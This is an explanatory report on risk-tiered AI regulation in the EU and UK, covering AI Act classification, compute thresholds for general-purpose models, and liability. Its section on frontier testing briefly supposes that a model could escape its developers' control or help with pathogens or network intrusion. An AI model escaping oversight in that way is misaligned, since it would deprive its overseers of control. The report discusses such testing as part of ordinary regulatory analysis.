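# Risk-tiered AI regulation and mandatory pre-deployment risk assessment in the EU and the UK

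## Risk tiers, pre-deployment assessment and legal status

Risk-tiered regulation of artificial intelligence sorts AI products by the harm they could do and attaches heavier duties to the more dangerous ones. One such duty is a pre-deployment risk assessment, in which somebody examines what could go wrong with the product before release and records the result. The European Union has written both into its AI Act of 2024. The United Kingdom has no equivalent law, so its existing regulators each cover AI in their own sector. A government body, the AI Security Institute (AISI), also tests the most capable models by agreement with their developers.

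### Risk and the reason for tiers

Article 3 of the Act defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Suppose a bank uses a chatbot on its website to answer customers. In one conversation in a hundred, the chatbot misquotes a fee, which costs the customer €5. In one in a million, it leaks login details, and the customer loses €50,000. Risk is usually calculated by multiplying probability by impact, which gives an average loss of five cents per conversation for both failures, though few customers would consider them equally serious.

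If an AI model could give a user real help in making a dangerous pathogen, the harm could be enormous, but nobody knows how often it would occur, so nobody can calculate the risk by multiplying severity by frequency. In *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, Fry (2025) argues that such cases are deep uncertainties rather than risks, and that lawmakers who label a technology "high risk" imply a calculation they have never shown. This objection applies most strongly to the newest and most capable models, and less to software that ranks job applicants, because an auditor can count that software's errors.

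Regulators sort products by risk because they have too few staff to examine everything. Fry traces the approach's popularity to Britain in the 1990s, where policymakers wanted to answer complaints of over-regulation and still put resources where the danger was. The EU gives a similar reason in *Recital 26* of the AI Act, which ties the type and content of the rules to the intensity and scope of the risks. On this view, most AI needs little attention. In *Risk levels*, Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, lists spam filters, computer games and customer service chatbots among the applications that face minimal rules or none. A single set of rules for all AI would be too strict for spam filters or too lax for medical devices.

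Sorting risks into tiers takes judgement as well as measurement. Drawing on the regulation scholars Julia Black and Robert Baldwin, Fry lists five tasks for any risk-based regulator: decide who or what is at risk and how much risk is tolerable, assess the risk, put it in a category, and assign institutions and resources to that category. The first two are political choices that better data would not settle. Fry gives the example of a regulator who has to weigh biodiversity loss against poverty, which have no common unit.

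### Rules before release and liability after harm

A government can make a company meet certain rules before it releases a product, or it can let the company release what it likes and make it pay for any harm afterwards, which is called liability. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984), the classic economic treatment of this choice, gives four factors that decide it: whether the company or the authority knows more about the danger, whether the company could pay in full for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each approach costs to run.

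For Wren's misquoted fees, liability does well on all four criteria. Alder and the bank know the product better than any official does, the sums are small, the customer knows whom to blame, and courts get involved only if somebody complains. In the pathogen case, liability does badly on two of the criteria, because investigators might never trace an attack back to a chatbot and Alder could not pay for the damage from a pandemic.

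Economists call a company in that last position judgment-proof. Say Alder is worth €2 billion, and a release has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing €100 billion of damage. The expected harm is €100 million, but Alder can lose only what it has, so its own expected loss is €2 million. If a €10 million safeguard removed the danger, it would prevent €100 million of expected harm, yet Alder would have no financial reason to buy it. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) finds this problem among developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time), along with several similar distortions, including a race for market share and overconfident founders. Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, proposes compulsory insurance against catastrophic losses, so that an insurer with its own money at stake would police the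 developer. Trout does not compare this in any depth with direct regulation.

Liability has the advantage of applying only to harms that happen. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) notes that companies therefore bear no costs for dangers that turn out to be imaginary. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) concludes from the same property that liability cannot prevent every harm and needs to be combined with regulation. Which consideration matters more depends largely on whether society could absorb the harm and then compensate for it.

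Governments can use both regulation and liability. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, finds that combining them is generally best, because the regulator lacks knowledge and the threat of a lawsuit is too weak. A compulsory assessment partly addresses the regulator's lack of knowledge by requiring the company to write down what it knows before anyone gets hurt.

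Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (April 2025) described liability as the default way in which the United States governed frontier AI, but it predates the newer state laws. The EU uses both liability and pre-deployment rules. Its new directive on defective products extends the definition of "product" to software, according to the European Parliament's summary. Recital 13, in the copy that Lexaris publishes, makes clear that liability without proof of fault covers AI systems however a company supplies them. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* brought that date forward by one day.

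The Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Parliament split in October 2026 over whether to revive it. Socialist and Green members wanted AI companies to be liable for harm as other manufacturers are. Arba Kokalari, the centre-right member who had led Parliament's work on amending the AI Act, replied that the Act was already a full rulebook. That reply is weak on Shavell's analysis, because rules for release and a duty to pay for harm serve different purposes. It is fairer to ask whether the product directive already makes AI companies sufficiently liable for harm.

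### Systems, models, providers and deployers

Wren is a system that contains a model, which Alder trained on large amounts of text. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a model consists of its architecture and trained parameters, and that a system consists of the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. Wren's other components might be a chat window, a filter that blocks some requests, and a link to the bank's table of fees. Alder could sell the same model to a hospital and to a games studio, and each would build a different system on it, with different dangers.

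The boundary between an AI system and an AI model is not fully settled. Sun and colleagues found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms, but only 43 of "AI model" and related terms. The AI Act defines an AI system and a general-purpose AI model (one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks), but not an AI model in general. The distinction has mattered in real disputes. In 2023 the Italian data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data OpenAI had used in training, then let it return after OpenAI added disclosures to the service. Sun and colleagues point out that this remedy applied to the system, while the data may have remained embedded in the model.

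AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on a user's behalf, have no separate category. The European Commission reasons that the rules for models and for systems both apply to them, because an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and has some kind of interface.

The Act also divides duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops a system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority in the course of its work. Alder is the provider of Wren and of the model inside it, and the bank is a deployer. If the bank commissioned its own chatbot and launched it under its own brand, it would also become a provider. A customer who chats with Wren at home is neither a provider nor a deployer. British and American writers usually use "developer" for the Act's "provider",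 and by "pre-deployment" testing they mean testing before the developer releases the product, even if a bank deploys it later.

### Five levels of obligation

Duties on developers differ in how much they limit a developer's control over whether to release a model. The lightest duty is to publish a safety policy. Alder, for example, posts a document that names the severe harms it looks for in its models and states what it will do if it finds signs of them. Outsiders can then compare what the company does with what it said it would do, but they cannot tell from the document whether Alder ran any tests.

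A duty to carry out an assessment goes further. Alder must work out how Wren could cause harm, estimate how likely and how serious each harm is, test the product, reduce the dangers it finds and keep a record. In *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems*, Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues (2026) find these steps in the EU's requirements for high-risk systems, along with a requirement to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse. For example, the bank's customers will ask Wren for tax advice whether or not Alder intended it for that use. The weakness of this duty is that Alder assesses its own product.

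Testing by outsiders partly addresses that problem. A government institute or an independent laboratory gets access to Wren before the public does and runs experiments of its own choosing. How much it learns depends on how many days it has, whether it can switch off Wren's filters, and whether it may publish. Alder may still be free to release Wren even if the testers find something alarming.

A fixed threshold removes some of that freedom. A rule might require Wren to refuse at least 99 of every 100 requests for help with a nerve agent, or forbid Alder from releasing a model that can break into a defended computer network unaided. It matters who chooses the test, the number and the conditions, because a company that sets its own threshold can change it the week before a launch.

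The heaviest duty is to wait for official approval, as makers of medicines must. Alder sends its evidence to an authority and may not release Wren until the authority agrees. Compared with the lighter duties, this shifts both the disadvantage of delay and the burden of proof from the regulator to Alder, which must show that Wren is safe enough.

Meeting one of these levels does not always mean meeting the others. For example, an authority could approve Wren based on Alder's paperwork without any outside testing, and Alder could check itself against a threshold that a legislature had set.

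### From pledge to approval

Whether such duties are "voluntary" or "statutory" is a separate question, and a matter of degree. The least binding form is a public pledge, such as the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that leading developers made around the Seoul AI summit of 2024. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* uses these commitments as its example of guidance without legal force. If Alder broke such a pledge, it would face embarrassment and perhaps lose some customers.

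The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models is only partly voluntary. Companies choose whether to sign it, but the underlying legal duty applies either way. The European Commission and the board of member states that advises on the Act have confirmed that signatories can show compliance by following the code. If Alder does not sign, it must demonstrate compliance by other means, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Signatories get less paperwork and more legal certainty, as the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* explains. The chapter on safety and security concerns only the few providers with the most advanced models.

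The Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 55*. Systemic risk is the risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most capable models. Providers carry out the assessment themselves and need nobody's permission to release a model. A duty of this sort can also become law before it applies. The duties for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit, start only on 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator.

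The strictest approach is a legal ban on releasing a system without approval. Part of the AI Act works roughly this way. A notified body, an independent organisation with official authority to examine products, must certify certain high-risk systems before sale.

Across most of this range, what a developer is expected to do can vary independently of whether the law requires it. Under British practice, Alder might let government scientists test its model for weeks with no law requiring it, while a statute elsewhere might require it only to publish a policy. So if developers tested more carefully in one jurisdiction than in another, the reason could be that the duty there was legally binding or that it was more demanding.

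### Two traditions

Much of the AI Act comes from European product-safety law, the rules behind the CE mark on toys and machinery. That law applies to products with an intended purpose. The maker carries out a conformity assessment to show that the product meets the legal requirements, usually relying on harmonised standards, which translate those requirements into engineering terms. This method suits products whose uses the maker can describe and whose failures leave a record.

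The other tradition is testing frontier models for dangerous capabilities, a practice that developed among AI developers, independent evaluators and, later, government bodies such as AISI. A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose, so testers ask what it could do if someone misused it or it escaped control. For instance, they have it try to break into a simulated network, or question it about the steps towards a biological weapon. Such a result shows that a harm is possible, but doesn't give its probability or severity, the two quantities in the definition of risk. Probability also depends on who gets access to the model and what they want, and severity on how well everyone else can defend themselves.

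The AI Act combines both traditions. Its rules for high-risk systems follow the product tradition, while its definition of systemic risk refers to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the threshold rises as models improve. Wren could fall under both approaches, as a customer service chatbot that has hardly any duties itself but is built on a model with some of the heaviest.

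Comparing the EU and the UK raises three questions. The first is how each sorts AI systems and models, and whether that sorting reflects the harm they could do. The second is what an assessment examines and who checks it. The third is whether developers behave differently when the law requires an assessment.

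## How the EU AI Act sorts systems by use

The Act sorts AI systems mostly by what people will use them for, and much less by how they work. It has four tiers, which the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) labels unacceptable risk, high risk, transparency risk and minimal to no risk. To place a system in a tier, a provider works through five questions:

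1. Does the Act ban the practice?
2. Does the system belong to a product that EU safety law already covers?
3. Does its purpose appear on a list of sensitive uses?
4. If so, does an exemption apply?
5. Must anyone tell people that they are dealing with AI?

Providers answer these questions themselves. National market surveillance authorities, which police products already on sale, can overrule them.

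The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for comment on 19 May, gives the most detailed guidance on which systems count as high-risk. According to the compliance company Secure Privacy, the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. No final version seems to have appeared by early December. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The draft also predates the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the July 2026 amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which changed some of the tiers.

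### Banned practices

Article 5 lists the practices the Act forbids outright, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to *Chapter II*, a page on an independent site about the Act. The practices originally banned include the use of systems that manipulate people or exploit their weaknesses, and most police use of live facial recognition in public places.

The rules for emotion recognition, for example, depend heavily on how it is used. An employer may not use software to read employees' feelings from their faces, except for medical or safety reasons. If a shop uses the same software on its customers, the European Commission would normally treat it as high-risk, so the shop may use it if it meets the Act's requirements. Software that works out the tone of an article from its wording falls outside the biometric rules because wording is not biometric data.

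According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, Parliament and the Council added two bans in July 2026, which took effect on 2 December. They cover AI systems that generate or alter realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's consent, and systems that generate or alter child sexual abuse material.

A provider breaks these bans if it sells a system made to produce the banned output. It also breaks them if it lacks adequate safeguards and the system's design makes such output foreseeable and easy to reproduce. Suppose users of a company's general image generator find that a simple request turns a holiday photo into a nude. Under the rules that the European Parliament and Council adopted, the company may sell the generator only with measures that reliably prevent this, such as training it to refuse or filtering its output. The company must also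 correct any misuse it learns about. An organisation that gets round the filters to make such images is itself breaking the ban.

*Chapter II* describes Article 5 as applying regardless of a provider's safeguards. That does not fit the new bans, since good safeguards can keep an image generator legal. The generator's provider has to consider foreseeable misuse, much as the provider of a high-risk system does.

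### Products and their safety components

A system that Article 5 does not ban may still be high-risk because of the product it belongs to. Annex I lists EU safety laws for products such as toys, lifts, medical devices and cars. Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is one of these products or a safety component of one, and the product law requires an outside body to assess the product.

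Some safety components are meant to prevent harm, such as a camera system that stops a factory robot when somebody steps into its cell. Others have a different purpose but would endanger people if they failed. The European Commission gives the example of software that tunes the combustion in a household gas appliance to save energy, which is a safety component if a fault could produce carbon monoxide. Software that only learns when a household likes its heating on is not a safety component, because a fault would leave a room cold or raise the bill. A program that recommends music in a connected toy is not one either.

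Some product laws let manufacturers that follow harmonised standards skip the check by an outside body. The AI system is still high-risk, so manufacturers cannot change its tier by choosing an easier procedure.

In July, Parliament and the Council set out to narrow this category because they thought the old definition of a safety component could cover more systems than the danger justified. They specified that a component has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. Software used solely for convenience, efficiency or similar non-safety purposes no longer qualifies. They also excluded products that need an outside check only for reasons such as radio interference. But they kept the rule about dangerous failures, so the gas appliance software is still a safety component. The Commission had interpreted the old definition in much the same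 way in a draft two months earlier. The new wording will probably settle some disputes about borderline cases without removing many products from the category.

Parliament and the Council went further for machinery, moving it from Section A of Annex I to Section B, where most of the AI Act does not apply directly. The AI that stops a factory robot can still be high-risk, but the EU's machinery regulation will set its maker's duties. The Commission must add matching AI requirements to that regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Whether workers near the robot are as well protected as before depends on how closely the Commission follows the original requirements.

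### Listed purposes

If software is not part of a regulated product, its classification depends on whether Annex III lists its purpose. The annex covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes.

A system can operate in one of these areas without being high-risk, because each area has a closed list of high-risk uses. The essential services list, for instance, includes software that evaluates a person's creditworthiness, but not software that evaluates only companies. An accounting firm that uses AI to meet its legal duty to detect money laundering falls outside the law enforcement entries, because it acts on its own behalf rather than for the police.

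Whether a system is on the high-risk list depends on the purpose its provider gives in the instructions, technical documents and sales material. Wren, Alder's chatbot for the bank, is not on the list if Alder offers it for answering questions about fees, but it is if Alder's brochure shows it deciding who gets a loan. Ruling out credit decisions in the terms of service would not take Wren off the list while the brochure promotes them. If Alder sells Wren as suitable for almost any use, the European Commission would take its purpose to include the high-risk uses. If the bank decides on its own to let Wren judge loan applications, the bank would take on the provider's duties.

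Adding a human reviewer doesn't take a system off the high-risk list. The European Commission reasons that a reviewer cannot change what the system is for, and that high-risk systems must already have human oversight. A provider also can't avoid this classification by splitting a system into small parts that each look harmless. If the parts together influence a decision about a person, the Commission would classify them as one system, and it applies the same rule to AI agents that work together.

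### The exemption, and how profiling cancels it

Under Article 6(3), a provider can take a listed system out of the high-risk tier if the system does one of these things:

- performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the grade applied for;
- improves work that a person has already finished, for example by making the language clearer;
- looks for patterns or deviations in past decisions, without replacing or influencing the original assessment unless a person properly reviews the result;
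- prepares for an assessment, for example by finding the relevant legal provisions.

In each case, lawmakers assumed that the system would have no material influence on the decision itself.

The exemption never covers a system that profiles people. Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate something about a person, such as performance at work, reliability or health. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, because it need not involve a judgement about them. The Commission gives the example of software that compares a company's new hiring decisions with its past ones. The software could qualify for the exemption as a check on patterns, but it would lose the exemption if it also evaluated the personal characteristics of the recruiters who held the interviews, because that is profiling.

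A provider that relies on the exemption must write down its reasons before release and register the system in an EU database. The July amendment kept the registration but simplified what the provider has to enter. After release, authorities can ask for the reasons, reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the high-risk duties, but no authority has to agree to the exemption before the product goes on sale.

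### Transparency duties

Article 50 sets duties to inform people, which can apply to high-risk systems as well as others. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the current text. Providers must ensure people know they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious, and must mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it. Deployers must disclose deepfakes and tell people when using emotion recognition on them. Providers whose generators were already on the market before 2 August 2026 had four more months to add the marking.

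If Wren only answers questions about fees, it falls into this tier. The bank's customers must be able to tell that they are talking to a machine, but Wren doesn't have to meet the high-risk requirements. A spam filter has no such disclosure requirement.

### Recruitment tools as an example

Annex III lists AI systems for recruiting or selecting people, and the European Commission's *Employment*, a page of worked examples, covers many tools that a personnel department might buy. Together with the draft guidelines, it gives these results for some fairly similar products:

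| Tool | On the list? | Exempt? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags discriminatory wording in job adverts | No | Does not arise | No high-risk duties |
| Writes a job description from tasks and qualifications that a recruiter has chosen | Yes, if it is meant to affect applicants' prospects | Yes, as a narrow procedural task | Provider documents and registers it |
| Writes the description and also chooses the qualifications | Yes | No | High-risk |
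| Ranks candidates for a recruiter | Yes | No | High-risk |

The two description writers could run on the same language model and differ only in what the recruiter types in, so a vendor could move its product from exempt to high-risk by adding one feature. In the high-risk version, the software decides what the job requires, which affects who can get it. The European Commission adds that a description drafted from biased data, such as records of a company's past hiring, can disadvantage some groups.

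The ranking tool is high-risk even though recruiters can override it, because its scores are a main input to their decision. It would probably also be high-risk because it profiles candidates, since ranking them means evaluating them.

The wording checker is hard to classify. In the Commission's example, human experts define and review the patterns that the software looks for. The example does not cover a checker that uses a language model, without expert-defined patterns, to identify discriminatory phrases and suggest alternatives.

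Classification also depends on who controls the tool. Software that a jobseeker uses to rank vacancies is not on the high-risk list, because the employer has no part in it, but software that an employment agency uses to suggest vacancies to jobseekers is high-risk. Even if the calculation is the same in both cases, a jobseeker can ignore the first ranking and look elsewhere, while the agency's software affects which vacancies its clients see.

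### How well the sorting works

There is little evidence so far, partly because the rules for listed uses start only in December 2027 and authorities have had nothing to enforce. The European Commission published its first yearly review of the bans and the Annex III list in May 2026. Most member states at the relevant meeting, held in spring 2025, saw no need to change the bans, and many said the same about the list. But they also said they had almost no experience of either, so their answers are weak support for leaving them unchanged. Seven weeks after the review came out, Parliament and the Council adopted the two new bans.

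In the July amendment, lawmakers acknowledged that the old definition of a safety component was not clear enough for providers to tell whether their systems met it. The Act had by then been in force for nearly two years.

Annex III also appears hard to apply. The Commission's draft guidelines take more than 140 pages to explain it, and some of the distinctions are very fine. Software that organises CVs into a database for recruiters to search is exempt, but software that searches CV databases using a recruiter's criteria and produces a shortlist is high-risk. Many products presumably do both, or soon will. The Commission's own page describes the CV organiser's work as a narrow procedural task but cites the paragraph on preparatory tasks. The software is exempt either way, but the mistake might leave a small company without a lawyer unsure which exemption to claim.

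The Commission expects most AI systems in the eight areas to fall outside the high-risk tier. Of the 20 recruitment tools on its page, nine are high-risk, five are exempt and six are not on the list, but these examples cannot confirm that expectation because the Commission chose them to illustrate the borders, not to represent the market. The EU database will eventually show how many providers claim the exemption. Providers who decide that their product was never on the list don't have to register, so the database won't count them, and outsiders will find their decisions the hardest to check.

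### Lists or measured risk

A fixed list might pick out the wrong systems even if everyone could apply it easily. Legal scholars including Martin Ebers, Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt have objected that such lists sort systems more by sector than by measured risk.

A provider can go through all five questions without estimating how often its system causes harm or how bad the harm is. Parliament and the Council made that judgement when they wrote the list. The exemption depends on the kind of task, and the European Commission confirms that there is no separate assessment of whether the system poses a significant risk.

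Sorting by use makes the list too broad. A tool that ranks ten applicants for a bakery job is in the same tier as one that ranks a million applicants a year. A tool stays in that tier even if years of audits have found that it treats candidates fairly.

The high-risk list also leaves out some systems that can cause harm. In the July amendment, the European Parliament and Council give the example of biased software that scores applications for public permits or licences, which can keep some groups from using public services. The amendment lets providers and deployers of such systems process sensitive personal data to check for bias, but doesn't require them to check. The draft guidelines also exclude software that assesses a company's owner who personally guarantees the company's loan, because the company is the main beneficiary, even though the owner could lose as much as any private borrower.

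The main argument for lists is that they are predictable. A company can look up a use before it builds anything, whereas a rule based on measured harm would need data that often exist only once people have used the system. The European Commission can add a use to the high-risk list without new legislation if it falls within the eight areas and is at least as risky as the uses already there, considering both the severity and probability of harm. It can also remove a use that no longer poses a high risk, if overall protection does not fall. Adding a ninth area or another ban would require new legislation.

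This is a good argument for using a list to decide which new systems need scrutiny, but a weaker one for keeping a system in the high-risk tier after years of use, because by then its provider should have data on how it performs. The Commission can add conditions to Article 6(3), and could use this power to exempt systems with good measured results. It would then have to decide which errors to count and how many to accept, which it doesn't have to do under the present lists.

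Other governments have also chosen to sort AI by use. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, places extra duties on "high-impact" AI in listed fields such as hiring and loan screening. Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act would also have regulated "high-impact" systems, but the bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025.

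## How laws single out the most capable models

Lawmakers can't classify the model inside Wren by its use, because it has no single purpose and its marketing won't mention help with a pathogen. They therefore needed to measure something about the model itself, preferably something its developer knows before release. Most chose training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train the model.

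### Why lawmakers chose compute

Models generally become more capable with more parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) and more training data, and both increase the compute used in training. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that a precise list of capabilities and tasks was not feasible, whereas companies can estimate compute fairly easily. The Commission also calls compute an imperfect proxy.

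The United States used such a threshold first. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report models above 10²⁶ FLOP. The order is no longer in force, but most state bills still refer to its threshold, and EU negotiators used it as a benchmark, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS.

### The EU's two thresholds

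The AI Act does not specify how to measure the range of tasks that makes a model general-purpose. Under the European Commission's rule of thumb, a model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. 10²³ FLOP is roughly the compute needed to train a one-billion-parameter model on a large amount of data.

A small model can exceed this threshold while a larger one does not. One of the Commission's examples has 3.8 billion parameters and took 7.5 × 10²² FLOP to train. Another has only 600 million parameters but took 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, because its developer trained it on about eleven times as many tokens (words or parts of words). The threshold also has exceptions. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if it took 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and an unusually versatile model counts as general-purpose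 even below the threshold.

The Act's heavier duties apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk. Under Article 51, the main test is whether a model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model meets this test if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

Under Article 52, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. Companies reserve computing capacity in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate a model's total training compute before the main training run begins. A provider can therefore notify the Commission before there is a model to test.

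The provider can argue in its notification that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but it has to supply the evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark scores. Alder could not rely on Wren's filters, because the Commission regards safeguards as a way to manage systemic risk, not as proof that there is none. Alder's duties would continue while the Commission considered the argument.

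The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General-Purpose AI Obligations*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, explains that the Commission uses the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the number of parameters, the size of the dataset and the kinds of input and output. Once six months have passed since the designation, a provider with new reasons can ask for a reassessment.

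### Higher thresholds in US states

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, uses a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers whose revenue also reached $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York's RAISE Act ended up with the same two criteria, according to CSIS.

An earlier, more complicated version of the New York bill covered models that took 10²⁶ FLOP and at least $100 million of compute. It also covered distilled models, which are trained on the outputs of stronger ones, if they cost at least $5 million. CSIS links this second category to concern about DeepSeek-R1, a cheap and capable Chinese model released in January 2025. It suggests that legislators dropped the category because other techniques might also produce small, powerful models.

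The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has since become the third state with a frontier AI law. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe the New York and Illinois laws as similar frameworks inspired by California's.

### Estimating a model's compute

For a standard large language model, training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, and working backwards from the error to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

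Suppose Alder's model uses 200 billion parameters to process each token, and Alder trained it on 10 trillion tokens. Some designs use only part of the model at a time, in which case only these active parameters count. The estimate is:

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Alder could check this against its hardware records by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, each chip's top speed and the share of that speed the chips achieved. 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips would need about four weeks, using the European Commission's figures of 989 trillion operations per second for each chip and 50% use.

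| Threshold | Alder's model |
|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose: 10²³ FLOP | 120 times the threshold |
| EU, presumed systemic risk: 10²⁵ FLOP | 20% above it |
| California and New York: 10²⁶ FLOP, plus the revenue test | About an eighth of the compute threshold, so outside it whatever Alder earns |

The 20% margin is smaller than the 30% error the Commission allows in estimates, so the true figure could be as low as 8.4 × 10²⁴, which is below the threshold.

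Alder also has to count the compute used for fine-tuning (further training for particular tasks or behaviour) and for generating private training data, including any samples it throws away. If Alder had used 7 trillion tokens, the main run would have taken 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but another 2 × 10²⁴ for fine-tuning and generated data would have put the model over the threshold.

If the bank fine-tuned Alder's model itself, it would normally become the provider of the modified model only by using more than a third of the original compute, or 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), so few customers will come close to that threshold.

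### Advantages of compute

The main advantage of compute is that developers can estimate it when they can still only predict a model's abilities. It is also harder to dispute than a test result, which depends on the choice of questions and how hard the testers try. A compute threshold excludes most of the industry with little effort, since a company that fine-tunes a small model for customer service can see at once that it is far below 10²⁵ operations.

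Compute is much harder to check from outside. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that developers increasingly withhold parameter counts and dataset sizes. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, sometimes has to infer compute from benchmark scores. For models whose compute it knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, enough to put Alder's model on either side of the EU threshold. A regulator can ask for a company's records, but even then, *Training compute thresholds*, a study for the EU, finds that compute is difficult to estimate for complex model designs and that standard methods are needed.

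### What compute misses

Better algorithms let developers reach the same level of ability with less compute each year, so increasingly capable models fall below a fixed compute threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who, partly for this reason, calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk."

Distillation is a more direct way to avoid the threshold. Suppose a rival asks Alder's model millions of questions and trains a small model on the answers, using 10²⁴ FLOP in all. Under the European Commission's rules, the rival must count the operations that produced the answers if the answers are not public, but not the 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP used to train Alder's model. The small model stays well under the threshold, even though much of its ability came from a model above it.

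Developers can also get more out of a finished model by letting it reason for longer, or by having it produce many answers and choosing the best. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that a capability needing 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10²⁴ in a model that does more work at run time. On these illustrative figures, the second model would fall below the threshold by a factor of ten. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends including run-time computation in the measure. But users and deployers decide much of that computation after release, so a combined measure would lose the advantage of being known in advance.

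These gaps probably matter least for the most capable model at any time, because its developer is likely to combine the best algorithms with a very large amount of compute. They matter more for models slightly behind it, since a model that can help someone make a pathogen is no less dangerous because a better one exists. Ansari concludes that compute thresholds are useful for initial screening but insufficient alone, which seems right. The EU's power to designate smaller models partly fills the gap, if the Commission learns of them in time.

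### How many models exceed the thresholds

CSIS, using Epoch AI's data, counted three models above 10²⁶ FLOP in May 2026 (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. By that count, about eighteen models would be above the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and California's law would cover only two developers, xAI and OpenAI.

Both totals are probably too low. Epoch AI's list, which stops in mid-2025, already had 33 models above 10²⁵, including several without a numerical estimate. Epoch put Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10²⁶, which would bring Anthropic under the state laws, but labelled that figure speculative. It put GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵, below California's threshold. Nobody outside the companies can say with confidence which models the state laws cover.

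Far more models exceed the lower EU threshold. Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10²³ FLOP by the summer of 2025, and another 126 that might be, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not?*

These numbers will grow if the thresholds stay where they are. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. The 2030 figure ranged from 61 if investment stalled to 528 if it boomed. According to Stanford HAI, the compute behind notable models has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. At that rate, compute grows tenfold in roughly two years, so California's higher threshold only delays the problem.

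The European Commission can change the EU threshold without new legislation, and its *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the threshold as under review. Raising it would keep the number of covered models manageable, but would also release providers of some older models from their duties, even though those models would be as capable as before.

Providers of such models can already argue for an exemption, because the legal standard rises as the most advanced models improve. Alder's 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP is less than Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. If Alder's benchmark scores were also well behind the leaders', it would have a reasonable case for exemption, even if its model could do everything that worried lawmakers when they wrote the Act.

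### Capabilities, companies and users

A law could set its threshold by capability, for example by covering any model that can break into a defended computer network unaided. This would cover a distilled model as easily as a large one. But somebody would have to test every model that might qualify, and the developer would not know whether its model was covered until it had trained it. Using compute to choose which models to test first can reduce that work. The European Commission says it may use benchmarks in future to decide which models are general-purpose, and it is looking for measures that smaller companies could apply easily.

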